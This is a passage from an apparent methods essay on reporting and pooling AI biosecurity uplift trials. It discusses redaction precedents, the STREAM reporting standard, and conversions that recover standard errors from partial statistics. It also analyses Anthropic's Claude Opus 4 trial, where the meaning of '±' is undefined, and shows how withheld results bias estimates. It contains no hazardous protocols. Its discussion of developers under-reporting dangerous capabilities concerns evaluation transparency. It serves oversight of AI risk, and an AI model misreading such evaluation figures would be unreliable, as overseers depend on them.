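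According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, that the data might improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on influenza. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. Both sides agreed that a way to share sensitive findings with selected people was still critically needed, and the board noted that many of the unanswered questions were legal. On 20 April the director of the US National Institutes of Health announced that both papers should appear in full (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*).

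Redaction was hard to sustain in this case because the board wanted to remove the details that other scientists wanted to use. Redaction is easier to sustain for uplift trials. A developer can publish the numbers needed for pooling without vetting anyone or waiting for a government to build an access system.

The precedent is less encouraging for task texts and rubrics. A developer that promises to show them to qualified researchers, without naming a body to decide who qualifies, would repeat the arrangement that failed in 2012. The argument also began too late, after the two papers had been submitted to journals. The board wanted researchers to deal with such questions early. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers of an uplift trial could decide who may see the rubric.

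### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, proposes a simpler arrangement. A developer may leave out sensitive details without penalty if its report confirms that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them. The developer then has to trust one institute instead of every qualified scientist. Readers learn that someone has checked the omitted details, but the statement alone gives an analyst nothing to pool.

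The standard's 28 criteria cover details such as the number of test items, the mean or maximum score, a confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty, and the number and qualifications of any people whose scores provide a comparison. Developers should also publish an example question and answer, but may redact major parts as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give much narrower examples of hazardous information: detailed information about acquiring weapons, accomplishing critical parts of an attack, or specific pathogens where it is not widely known.

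They sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and changed or dropped criteria that specialists flagged as sensitive. They kept the requests for sample sizes and intervals, which is decent evidence that people who work on these risks do not consider such numbers dangerous.

STREAM's first version is for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say that meeting it would not be sufficient for an uplift trial, and they offer only provisional advice on such trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. They advise researchers to explain how they chose the task, describe participants' education and experience, state which models and safeguards they used, and be clear about what a small sample cannot show. The advice does not list the statistics that a report should contain, so researchers would have to look for those in the medical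 standards they recommend, such as the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like STREAM, it leaves out uplift trials. All three reports predate the standard, so the developers were not trying to meet it. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the reports, and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Security could explain why no report gave a complete example question, but hardly why none gave a redacted one, and it is difficult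 to see how it could explain the missing statement.

All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind's report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Since a competitor published each of these details for nearly the same test, neither can be much of a hazard.

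A harmless sentence about scoring can also change what a result means. OpenAI's o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggests no progress. On the harder version, where a model must find every correct answer, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI's report named the version used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder one, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that the choice mattered.

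### Reasons other than security

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, reach a similar conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They accept that Anthropic may have had a good reason not to publish the rubric for its Claude Opus 4 uplift trial. But Anthropic also left out the range of possible scores, which contains no biology. Its threshold for "significant additional risk" was a fivefold improvement on an internet-only baseline of 25%. That would require a score of 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%, and readers could not tell whether it did. Ho and Berg therefore think that avoiding hazards is unlikely to fully explain how little developers disclose. They add that developers have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or to test for them too little, since finding one creates extra work.

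They show that something besides security is involved, but they don't identify what. One possibility is commercial secrecy. Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property to a competitor as an information hazard, though it harms the company, not the public. Commercial secrecy could explain why a developer hides its prompts, its fine-tuning methods or the details of an unreleased model, but it would not explain a missing standard deviation.

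Developers and evaluators also have to keep test questions secret. Once a question is public, it may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well without being any more capable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, says that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially. In an uplift trial, participants may also find the answers online. Both risks are good reasons to withhold questions, answers and rubrics, but not scores. Participants' privacy is a reason to protect individual records and detailed backgrounds, but it has little bearing on a large group's results.

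Careless or hurried reporting seems the most likely explanation for a missing group size, since none of the others fits well, and it is also the easiest to correct. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing.

Reports seldom give a reason for each omission. A short explanation beside each gap would help, because some reasons stop applying over time. A developer can release test questions once it stops using the test, and details of an old model may lose their commercial value within a year or two, but a dangerous protocol may stay dangerous for decades.

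### Advice for trials, and a minimum

In their 2026 guidelines for randomised trials of AI in any field, Kelly and colleagues ask for much more openness than a biosecurity trial could safely provide. Besides the summary statistics for pooling, they want researchers to put participant-level data, rubrics and AI prompts in public repositories. Their guideline on sharing makes no exception for hazardous material. They also rank studies by three levels of transparency, each building on the one before: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, and having an independent party verify the work. On a strict reading, a trial with a secret rubric could never count as verified, even if an outside auditor had checked every mark.

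ISED's advice suits dangerous subjects better. It recommends transparency by default and confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, with different amounts of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developers. ISED advises evaluators to withhold datasets with safety-critical content, findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious users, and test sets that might leak into training data. Instead of publishing a sensitive dataset, evaluators can describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. ISED does not suggest withholding summary statistics.

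The minimum in the table below combines the statistics that Kelly and colleagues request with descriptions that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for uplift trials. The example is the tax trial, with an invented time limit and AI model. The last column gives a coarser version of each detail, for use when there is a specific reason to withhold the full one. If each person in a trial answers many questions, the published results should also include an effect and standard error that account for the repeated answers.

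| What to publish | Tax trial | Coarser version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned to each group, and how many the analysis includes | 50 and 50; all included | Standard error of each effect |
| Number who passed in each group | 20 and 10 | Log risk ratio of 0.69, standard error 0.33 |
| Mean and standard deviation of scores in each group | 60 and 48; 20 in both | Standardised mean difference of 0.6, standard error 0.20 |
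| Range of possible scores, and the pass mark | 0 to 100; 65 | None needed |
| Type of effect size, with its interval | Risk ratio of 2.0 (1.04 to 3.83) | None needed |
| Participants' relevant training | Adults with no accounting training | "Novices", with a definition |
| Type of task and time allowed | One practice tax return; three hours | "Financial paperwork; less than a day" |
| AI model, safeguards and any training in its use | Named public chatbot; safeguards on; no training | Year of the model's release; safeguards on or off |
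| What the comparison group could use | Internet only | None needed |
| How graders worked | One grader, unaware of the groups | None needed |
| Any decision threshold, and when the researchers set it | None | Whether the result crossed it, and whether it has changed |
| What is missing, why, and who has checked it | Tax form and marking guide; kept for reuse; checked by an outside examiner | Category of reason, such as "security" or "test reuse" |

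## Recovering effect sizes from partial statistics

Few published trials report every number in that minimum, but an analyst can often calculate a missing one from those reported. A standard error, a confidence interval and an exact p-value all depend on the standard deviation and the group sizes, so an analyst can often work backwards from one of them to the standard deviation. Medical reviewers do this routinely because reports of clinical trials have similar gaps. Higgins and colleagues also tell reviewers to ask the researchers for missing figures. A figure supplied by the researchers is better than one calculated with the formulas in the table.

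| Published statistic | Conversion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (SE) of one group's mean | SD = SE × √n | None |
| 95% interval for one group's mean | SD = √n × (upper − lower) / 2t | Interval symmetrical about the mean |
| 95% interval for the difference between two means | SE of difference = (upper − lower) / 2t | Same |
| t statistic for the difference | SE of difference = difference / t | None |
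| Exact p-value for the difference | Look up the t that gives this p-value, then divide as above | The p-value came from a t-test |
| Standard error of the difference | SD = SE / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) | Same SD in both groups |
| 95% interval for a ratio | SE of log ratio = (ln upper − ln lower) / 3.92 | Interval calculated on the log scale |
| Median and quartiles | Mean ≈ (q₁ + median + q₃) / 3; SD ≈ (q₃ − q₁) / a | Scores follow a bell curve |
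| Median, lowest and highest score | Mean ≈ (lowest + 2 × median + highest) / 4; SD ≈ (highest − lowest) / b | Same |

SD is the standard deviation, and n is the number of people in a group. The multiplier t is about 1.96 in large samples and higher in small ones. The divisors a and b also depend on the group size.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

Suppose the researchers in the tax trial had reported only that the AI group scored 12 points higher, with p = 0.0034 from a t-test. For two groups of 50, that p-value corresponds to a t of 3.0. Dividing 12 by 3.0 gives a standard error of 4, and dividing 4 by √(1/50 + 1/50) gives the correct standard deviation, 20.

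If they had written "p < 0.01" instead, the analyst would follow Higgins and colleagues' advice and assume p = 0.01, the least favourable value. The standard error would then be 4.6, and the trial would lose about a quarter of its weight. With "p < 0.05", it would lose more than half. If they had written only "not significant", the analyst would have no p-value to convert into a standard error.

Recovering a standard deviation from a small group's 95% confidence interval requires the t value for that group's size. For a group of eight it is 2.36, and an analyst who used 1.96 would overstate the standard deviation by a fifth and cut the trial's weight by almost a third. If the interval is not symmetric around the mean, the researchers may have calculated it on transformed scores, such as logarithms.

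The analyst also has to know which test produced a p-value. Hong and colleagues used one-sided Fisher's exact tests, which work from the counts and involve no standard error. Their main outcome had a risk ratio of 0.79 and p = 0.759. Treating 0.759 as an ordinary one-sided p-value gives a standard error of 0.34 for the log ratio, whereas the published counts give 0.65, so the conversion would give the result nearly four times its proper weight. Their published interval, 0.24 to 2.62, converts to 0.61, which is much closer but not exact because they calculated the interval by another method. It is best to use counts where they exist, then intervals, and p-values only as a last resort.

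### Medians and ranges

Some researchers publish a median instead of a mean, along with the quartiles (the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranked scores) or the lowest and highest scores. *Estimating the mean and variance from the median, range, and the size* (Hozo, Djulbegovic and Hozo, 2005) proposed the first widely used conversions. For groups of 16 to 70 people, it estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of the range.

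*Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size, median* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2014) showed that dividing the range by a fixed number estimates the standard deviation poorly, because the range tends to widen as more people take part. Dividing by 4 is right for about 27 people. For eight people the divisor should be 2.85, and dividing by 4 would make the standard deviation 29% too small and double the trial's weight. The divisor for the interquartile range changes less, from 1.14 for nine people to 1.35 for large groups.

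These divisors are derived for scores that follow a bell curve. Scores in uplift trials may often be skewed instead, since on a hard task most novices might get almost nowhere while one or two do well. Researchers often prefer medians when their data are skewed, so a reported median also suggests skew. Wan and colleagues also simulated several skewed distributions and found that their range method was off by only about 5%, but that figure is an average over 1,000 simulated samples, and the error in a single small trial can be far larger.

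Nine invented scores of 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20 and 85 have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. The quartile formulas give a mean of 13.3 and a standard deviation of 8.7, and the range formulas give 27.5 and 26.9. If the best person had scored 40 instead of 85, the true standard deviation would have been 10.9, but the quartiles would not have changed. They don't show how well the best person did, and in a misuse trial that person may matter most.

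The range does contain information about the spread of results, but it depends entirely on the two people with the highest and lowest scores, and Higgins and colleagues recommend against using it to estimate standard deviations. *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from commonly reported quantiles* (2019) rates the formula from Wan and colleagues as the best of its kind for standard deviations, and proposes two further methods for skewed data that are worth trying on a large trial. With eight or nine people per group, it is sensible to pool the trials with and without the converted result and see whether the answer changes.

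### Counts from percentages

Percentages are easier to convert, because the number of people who succeeded must be a whole number. Hong and colleagues report that 68.8% of the 77 people with AI succeeded at cell culture. That must be 53 people, since 52 would be 67.5% and 54 would be 70.1%. Similarly, 55.3% of the 76 people without AI must be 42. A reader can recover the count from a percentage rounded to one decimal place if the group has at most 1,000 people, or from a percentage rounded to a whole number if it has at most 100.

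This works only with the right group size. Hong and colleagues also report success rates of 79.7% and 62.5% among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 64 in each group (51 and 40 successes). If an analyst applied those percentages to the full groups of 77 and 76, no whole number of successes would match either one, which is a sign that the denominator is wrong.

A trial with no successes in one group needs a correction. If three of eight people succeed with AI and none of eight succeed without it, the risk ratio is infinite. The usual remedy, which Higgins and colleagues describe, is to add 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures in each group. The risk ratio becomes (3.5/9) ÷ (0.5/9), or 7, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 117. This estimate can be pooled, but it will have almost no weight.

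### Values read off a chart

Developers sometimes plot values that they leave out of the text. An analyst can use free software or a ruler to measure where a bar ends relative to two marks on the axis, then calculate its value. If the axis is logarithmic, the calculation has to use the logarithms of the marked values.

Means read from a plot are usually accurate, but error bars are harder to read accurately because they are short. A reading error of 0.005 changes a mean of 0.5 by 1%, but it changes an error bar 0.05 long by 10% and the trial's weight by about a fifth.

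The analyst also has to know what the error bars represent. Zhang and colleagues label them as standard errors in their charts of the coding tasks. In one of those tasks, people averaged 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. A reader could take the two means from the text and the two standard errors from the chart, and weight the result without knowing the group sizes. Without the label, a reader could not tell whether the bars were standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals, and the chart would be of little use.

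### The Claude Opus 4 trial

The same ambiguity affects an uplift trial by Anthropic, which reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for people with only the internet, 63% ± 13% for people with Claude Opus 4, and 42% ± 11% for people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Neither the description of the trial nor the caption of its chart defines "±", which could mean a standard deviation, a standard error, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

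The ratio of means for Claude Opus 4 is 63 ÷ 25, or 2.52. (Anthropic gives 2.53, presumably from unrounded scores.) Its standard error on the log scale is approximately:

SE of log ratio = √[(SE₁ / mean₁)² + (SE₂ / mean₂)²]

If each group had eight people and "±" is a standard deviation, each mean has a standard error of 13 ÷ √8, or 4.6. Dividing this by each group's mean gives 0.073 for the Claude group and 0.184 for the internet-only group. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.198 for the log ratio, so the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.7.

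The standard error of each mean is 13 ÷ 2.36, or 5.5, if the "±" value is half the width of a 95% interval, and 13 if it is a standard error.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | SD of scores | SE of log ratio | Ratio of means (95% interval) | Pooling weight | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 13 | 0.20 | 2.5 (1.7–3.7) | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 15.5 | 0.24 | 2.5 (1.6–4.0) | 17.9 | 2.4 |
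| Standard error | 36.8 | 0.56 | 2.5 (0.8–7.5) | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The weight changes eightfold between the top and bottom rows because a standard error is a standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. With ten people per group, it would change tenfold. The standardised mean difference is affected more because both the effect and its weight change.

The pooled ratio for invented trials A, B and C was 1.63. If "±" is a standard deviation, adding the Claude Opus 4 trial raises the ratio to 2.1, because the trial gets 54% of the total weight. If "±" is a standard error, the trial gets 13% of the weight and the ratio rises only to 1.7.

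These intervals are slightly too narrow for such small groups. Using a multiplier of about 2.26 instead of 1.96 would widen the interval in the top row to 1.6–3.9. The formula is also unreliable when a standard error is as large as half the mean, so the limits of 0.8 and 7.5 are rough.

#### Comparing the intervals with Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and judged that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. All three intervals for Claude Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable, whatever "±" means. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by noting that its estimate was close to the threshold, and its decision to add protections doesn't depend on the missing definition of "±".

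Two of the intervals exclude a ratio of 5, but this is not very reassuring, because a ratio of 5 is impossible here if scores stop at 100%, as Ho and Berg noticed. Anthropic also gives an unexplained alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means an average score of 80%, the Claude Opus 4 group was clearly below it unless "±" is a standard error. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, a group would have to average 105% to reach it.

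The definition matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with weaker protections after concluding that it did not meet the bar. Its ratio is 1.7. The 95% interval is 1.1 to 2.5 if "±" is a standard deviation, 1.0 to 2.7 if it is half of a 95% interval, and 0.5 to 5.3 if it is a standard error. So the trial supports Anthropic's conclusion if "±" is a standard deviation, supports it only barely if "±" is half an interval, and hardly supports it at all if "±" is a standard error. (Anthropic had other evidence about Claude Sonnet 4, including expert red-teaming.)

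#### Which meaning is most likely

The limits of the scale, 0 to 100%, give some evidence against reading "±" as a standard error. On that reading, the internet-only scores had a standard deviation of about 37 around a mean of 25, which is possible only if the scores were close to all-or-nothing. In a group of eight, for instance, one person could have scored 100%, another 65%, and the other six about 6% each. Since nobody can score below zero, at least one person with only the internet must have scored roughly 70% or more, which is above the average for people with Claude Opus 4. In a group of ten, someone must have scored above 80%. This would be strange, though not impossible. The other two meanings of "±" fit easily within the scale.

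Another clue comes from elsewhere in the same system card, where Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of a set of harmful requests. That "±" cannot be a standard deviation, because a yes-or-no result at 98.43% has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. In discussing those figures, Anthropic also refers to a "margin of error", which usually means half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

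If Anthropic used the symbol consistently, the best guess is that it marks half of a 95% interval in the uplift trial. But different teams ran the two tests and may have used it differently. *Tip for data extraction for meta-analysis*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, suggests comparing an ambiguous figure with known standard deviations from other studies. That doesn't help here because the card gives only a ratio, 1.53, for the earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

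An analyst could reasonably assume the intended meaning is half the width of a 95% interval for the main analysis, then repeat the calculation with the other two meanings. Anthropic could make this unnecessary by adding a sentence that says which meaning it intended.

### Two AI groups and one control group

Anthropic compared both models with the same internet-only group. Entering the two ratios, 2.5 and 1.7, into a meta-analysis as though they came from separate trials would count the people in that group twice. Cochrane warns against this in its handbook's chapter on unusual trial designs.

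If the internet-only group happened to contain eight unusually weak participants, both ratios would be too high. In this trial the two log ratios have a correlation of 0.83 under either meaning of "±", because most of the uncertainty comes from the internet-only group's low average. If "±" is a standard deviation, the average of the two log ratios has a standard error of 0.19. Treating them as independent gives 0.14, which nearly doubles the trial's weight in the pooled estimate. The standard error for Claude Opus 4 alone is 0.20, so the second AI group adds very little information about the average effect.

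Cochrane usually recommends merging groups given similar treatments. Merging the two Claude groups gives an average of 52.5% and a ratio of 2.1, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.1. This fairly summarizes how much the two models helped on average, but a developer deciding how to release each model needs separate results. Merging would also hide an important difference, since Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

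Another option is to keep one comparison and drop the other. This suits a synthesis of the most capable model available at each date, provided the analyst sets that rule before looking at the results. Otherwise the analyst could easily keep whichever ratio supports a preferred conclusion. Splitting the internet-only group into two groups of four is less satisfactory, because the two ratios remain correlated.

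The most complete solution is to enter both ratios along with their correlation. Anthropic has published nearly everything this requires, except the exact group sizes and the meaning of "±". The correlation depends on the internet-only group's mean and standard error, so outsiders could not calculate it if a developer published only two log ratios and their standard errors. The coarser disclosures suggested for two-group trials are therefore not quite enough for a trial with a shared control group.

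### An odds ratio described as "times more accurate"

Even a complete result is easy to misuse if it is mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe an odds ratio of 4.16 as a gain in accuracy.

An analyst can convert an odds ratio (OR) to a risk ratio with the success rate of the comparison group, p:

risk ratio = OR / (1 − p + p × OR)

With p = 0.05, roughly the accuracy of the novices without AI, this gives 4.16 ÷ 1.158, or 3.6. Dividing one accuracy level by the other gives about 3.4. The small gap comes from rounding, since the published "approximately 5%" could be 4.8%. Converting the ends of the published interval gives 2.4 to 5.3, but this treats the 5% as exact and so understates the uncertainty.

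The risk ratio implied by an odds ratio depends heavily on the comparison group's success rate. An odds ratio of 4.16 would correspond to a risk ratio of 2.3 if a quarter of the comparison group's answers had been correct, and 1.6 if half had been. An analyst with a redacted report that gave only "4.16 times" could not tell these cases apart.

Zhang and colleagues also write that performance on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another set of questions, increased about fourfold, but this is an ordinary ratio of average scores (0.413 ÷ 0.104). Their paper therefore reports two effects of about "4×" that measure different things, and readers can tell them apart only because the text around the confidence interval mentions odds.

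When one trial reports only an odds ratio and the others report counts, it is sometimes easier to calculate odds ratios for the others, as Higgins and colleagues suggest, than to convert the one odds ratio to a risk ratio. This requires no assumption about success rates, but readers may mistake the pooled odds ratio for a risk ratio, and the two can differ. The cell-culture result from Hong and colleagues, for example, has a risk ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of 1.79.

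### What the formulas cannot recover

All these conversions produce a mean, a count or a standard error. When these can't be recovered, an analyst must borrow a figure from another trial or leave the result out. Even complete summary statistics omit some information.

Summary statistics can hide differences in participants' backgrounds, or covariates. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people in the internet-only group with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Random assignment should balance such differences fairly well in that trial's groups of 77 and 76 people. With eight people per group, one group could easily get three of the four strongest participants. An analyst with participant-level data could adjust for this, but one with only a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 could not tell whether the group was strong or weak.

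Summary statistics also do not show how strongly repeated answers from the same person are correlated. Ignoring this correlation usually makes a result look too precise. But when the same people work both with and without AI, ignoring the pairing usually makes the result look less precise than it is, because comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in general ability.

Cochrane gives an example of ten people who each receive both treatments, with averages of 7.0 and 6.5. If each person's two results have a correlation of 0.68, the standard error of the difference is 0.58. If the results are uncorrelated, it is 1.03 and the trial gets a third of the weight, even though the means, standard deviations and number of people are the same. Ten participants also switched between conditions in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so an outsider with only the average scores could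 estimate a standard error that is too large or too small, and could not reconstruct the published interval.

Changes to the analysis are the hardest to undo. Hong and colleagues registered a two-proportion z-test, then replaced it with Fisher's exact test because so few people had completed the harder tasks. The switch was reasonable, and they made it before they learned who was in which group. Because they published the counts, anyone can still run the original test. For cell culture, it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, while Fisher's test gives 0.059.

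Anthropic obtained the ratio of 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 by applying an updated version of Deloitte's rubric to a trial from an earlier round of testing. Without either rubric or the participants' plans, an outside analyst cannot tell how much of the difference between 1.53 and 2.53 would remain if the graders had used the old rubric throughout.

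## When numbers cannot be recovered or trials never appear

No conversion works when a developer publishes an effect without the information needed to calculate its standard error, or does not publish the trial at all.

The invented trials A, B and C gave a pooled ratio of 1.63, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.49. Suppose that trial B's team publishes its ratio of 1.65 but withholds the standard error, 0.3. The simplest response is to drop B. Trials A and C have a total weight of 10.25 and a weighted sum of 4.85, so the pooled log ratio is 0.473 with a standard error of 0.312. This gives a ratio of 1.61, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.96. The interval now includes 1, so the pooled result no longer gives clear evidence of uplift, even though trial B took place and its result agreed with the others. Dropping B also assumes that poorly reported trials have the same average effect as well-reported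 ones.

### Borrowing a figure from other trials

Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine suggests filling in a missing standard error with a sensible value, such as the average from other studies. The average for A and C is 0.45, which gives a pooled interval from 0.98 to 2.68. That interval is still too wide because the average doesn't reflect B's larger size.

An analyst who knows the group sizes can do better by borrowing the spread of individual results instead. If A had 20 people per group, B had 36 and C had 13, multiplying the standard error by the square root of the group size gives 1.79 for A and 1.80 for C. Dividing 1.8 by √36 then gives 0.30, the correct standard error for B.

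Borrowing a spread works so well here only because the invented participants vary equally in all three trials. A log ratio is much noisier when few people in the comparison group succeed, so a spread borrowed from an easy task would give a trial of a hard task too much weight.

In medicine, borrowing has tested well. Furukawa, Barbui and colleagues, in *Imputing missing standard deviations in meta-analyses can provide accurate results*, checked it against the true figures in two meta-analyses of antidepressants. Longford (2021), in *Unreported standard errors in meta-analysis*, hid each standard error in turn in eight trials of the antidepressant mirtazapine. With all the data, the drug lowered depression scores by 2.06 points more than placebo. With a substitute for the hidden figure, the estimate stayed between 2.04 and 2.12 for seven of the eight trials. The exception was an outlier that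 was more precise than its size suggested. Substituting for its standard error moved the estimate to 2.75, but dropping the trial moved it to 3.41.

But those eight trials all used the same depression scale. Uplift trials usually differ in their tasks and scoring methods, so a spread borrowed from other trials is less trustworthy.

### Using a distribution or a range

An analyst can give the missing value a probability distribution instead of choosing one substitute. Suppose 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 seem equally likely for B. The analyst pools the trials once with each value and averages the three estimates. The squared standard error of that average is the mean of the three squared standard errors, plus a small amount for the disagreement between the estimates. The result is a ratio of 1.62, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.61.

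That interval only just excludes 1, and it would include 1 if the analyst thought 0.5 somewhat more likely. Trials A and C provide little evidence about which distribution is right, so the analyst would mostly be guessing. Longford estimated a distribution from four trials, and the weights drawn for the fifth still ranged from 0.01 to 15.6.

Bounds avoid that guess. Suppose that B's team disclosed only that each group had the same number of people, somewhere between 15 and 40. If the spread is 1.8, as in the other trials, the standard error is between 1.8/√40 and 1.8/√15, or 0.28 and 0.46. The analyst pools the trials at both ends:

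- With 15 people per group, the ratio is 1.62 (0.97 to 2.69).
- With 40 people per group, the ratio is 1.63 (1.08 to 2.46).

The interval excludes 1 if B had at least 21 people per group, and includes it otherwise. Longford calls this an impasse, because the admissible group sizes support both conclusions. An analyst should report the result as an impasse. A developer could resolve it by narrowing the range to "25 to 40", without giving the exact number.

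The pooled ratio barely moves here because B's result is close to the others. If B's ratio had been 4.5, the pooled ratio would be between 2.2 and 2.8, depending on B's size. Bounds can also mislead if the true value lies outside the range, and they would be wider if the spread were uncertain too.

| Response | Standard error for B | Pooled ratio (95% interval) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
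| None needed: full data | 0.30 | 1.63 (1.07–2.49) | |
| Drop B | None | 1.61 (0.87–2.96) | B's effect is like the others |
| Borrow the average standard error | 0.45 | 1.62 (0.98–2.68) | B is as precise as the others |
| Borrow the spread; group size known | 0.30 | 1.63 (1.07–2.49) | Participants vary equally in each trial |
| Use a distribution | 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 | 1.62 (1.01–2.61) | The three values are equally likely |
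| Report bounds | 0.28 to 0.46 | From 1.62 (0.97–2.69) to 1.63 (1.08–2.46) | The true size is in the range; the spread is 1.8 |

Bounds are also useful when the effect is missing. If B's team had published its standard error but described the effect only as "not significant", B's ratio could be anything from 0.56 to 1.80. The pooled ratio would then lie between 0.92 and 1.70 before allowing for sampling error. Entering "no effect" for B would give a pooled ratio of 1.25, below the 1.63 from the full data.

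### Results withheld because of what they show

All of these methods except bounds assume that the figure is missing for a reason unrelated to the result. If people decide what to publish after seeing the results, the pooled estimate will be biased.

If many trials have a true ratio of 1.65 and a standard error of 0.4 on the log scale, about 15% of them will find a ratio above 2.5 by chance. If security reviewers withhold those as too alarming, the rest will give a pooled ratio of about 1.48. If teams instead publish only significant increases, about a quarter of the trials will appear, with a pooled ratio of about 2.77. Adding more trials chosen in the same way only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong ratio.

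Security redaction would probably bias estimates of uplift downwards, as would developers' incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities. Other incentives may bias them upwards. Researchers may find it easier to publish a striking effect than a null one, and a developer may want to show that its model is capable or its tests are demanding.

Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. Paskov and colleagues counted three unpublished studies, and the reasons for withholding them don't show whether the results were high or low. Some alarming results have been published, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.

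Selection can also happen within a published trial. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged negative. A journal published the two trials only as a single combined analysis, which handled dropouts differently from the main analysis and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues pooled the main results from the FDA's files and found a standardised mean difference of 0.10, which was not significant.

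### The reboxetine trials

The antidepressant reboxetine shows how far unpublished trials can move a pooled result. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses treatments, asked the manufacturer, Pfizer, for a list of all its trials of the drug, but Pfizer did not at first provide a complete one. The institute found mentions of further trials in other publications and worked out that there had been at least 16, with about 4,600 patients. It had no access to data on almost two-thirds of those patients, so its preliminary report concluded that no meaningful assessment was possible.

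Pfizer then supplied most of the missing data. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) analysed 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and 74% of the patient data had been unpublished. The table compares reboxetine with placebo on remission, a fall in depression score below a set level.

| Evidence | Remission on reboxetine | Remission on placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
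|---|---|---|---|
| The one published trial | 60 of 126 | 34 of 128 | 2.51 (1.49–4.25) |
| All seven trials | 455 of 1,064 | 413 of 1,058 | 1.17 (0.91–1.51) |

The odds ratio in the published trial was more than twice as large as in the full data. In the two published placebo trials, patients on reboxetine were no more likely than those on placebo to drop out because of side effects, but across all eight trials with that outcome, the odds ratio for dropping out was 2.21.

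The institute's preliminary verdict is especially relevant to uplift trials. The institute did not yet have the missing results, but it knew roughly how many trials and patients were missing, so it did not rely on the published results.

### Funnel plots and selection models

Analysts have tried to detect missing trials from the published ones alone. A funnel plot shows each trial's effect against its standard error. Small trials should scatter widely around the average and large ones cluster near it, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small trials with unwelcome results stay unpublished, one side of the funnel will be sparse.

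The usual rule of thumb is to test for funnel-plot asymmetry only with ten or more trials. The standard test fits a straight line, whose slope must be 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level with three trials, but only 2.3 times with ten. A funnel plot of the reboxetine evidence on remission would have had a single point.

Cochrane warns against equating an asymmetrical funnel plot with publication bias, even when there are enough trials. Small uplift trials may find larger effects because they use experts or models without safeguards, while larger ones use novices and public products. A plot can also look symmetrical when results are missing. If all the trials are about the same size and reviewers withhold the highest results, the average effect falls, but the plot can remain symmetrical.

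Selection models describe the withholding with an equation. One common version, which Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*, set out, is:

probability of publication = Φ(α + β × y/s)

Here y is the effect, s is its standard error, and Φ converts any number into a probability. If β is positive, trials that find significant increases are more likely to appear. Security redaction would make β negative. The analyst estimates α and β together with the true effect, then corrects for the trials that the model implies are missing.

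Three published trials are too few to support that many estimates, because a low average could mean either that the effect is small or that large effects were withheld. Hu and colleagues note that most methods for estimating the selection from published data need many studies. When there are only a handful, they favour sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst assumes how much is missing and calculates how the answer would change.

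One such method, the Copas–Jackson bound, gives the largest bias that selection could cause in either direction. If the true effect doesn't vary between trials, the formula is:

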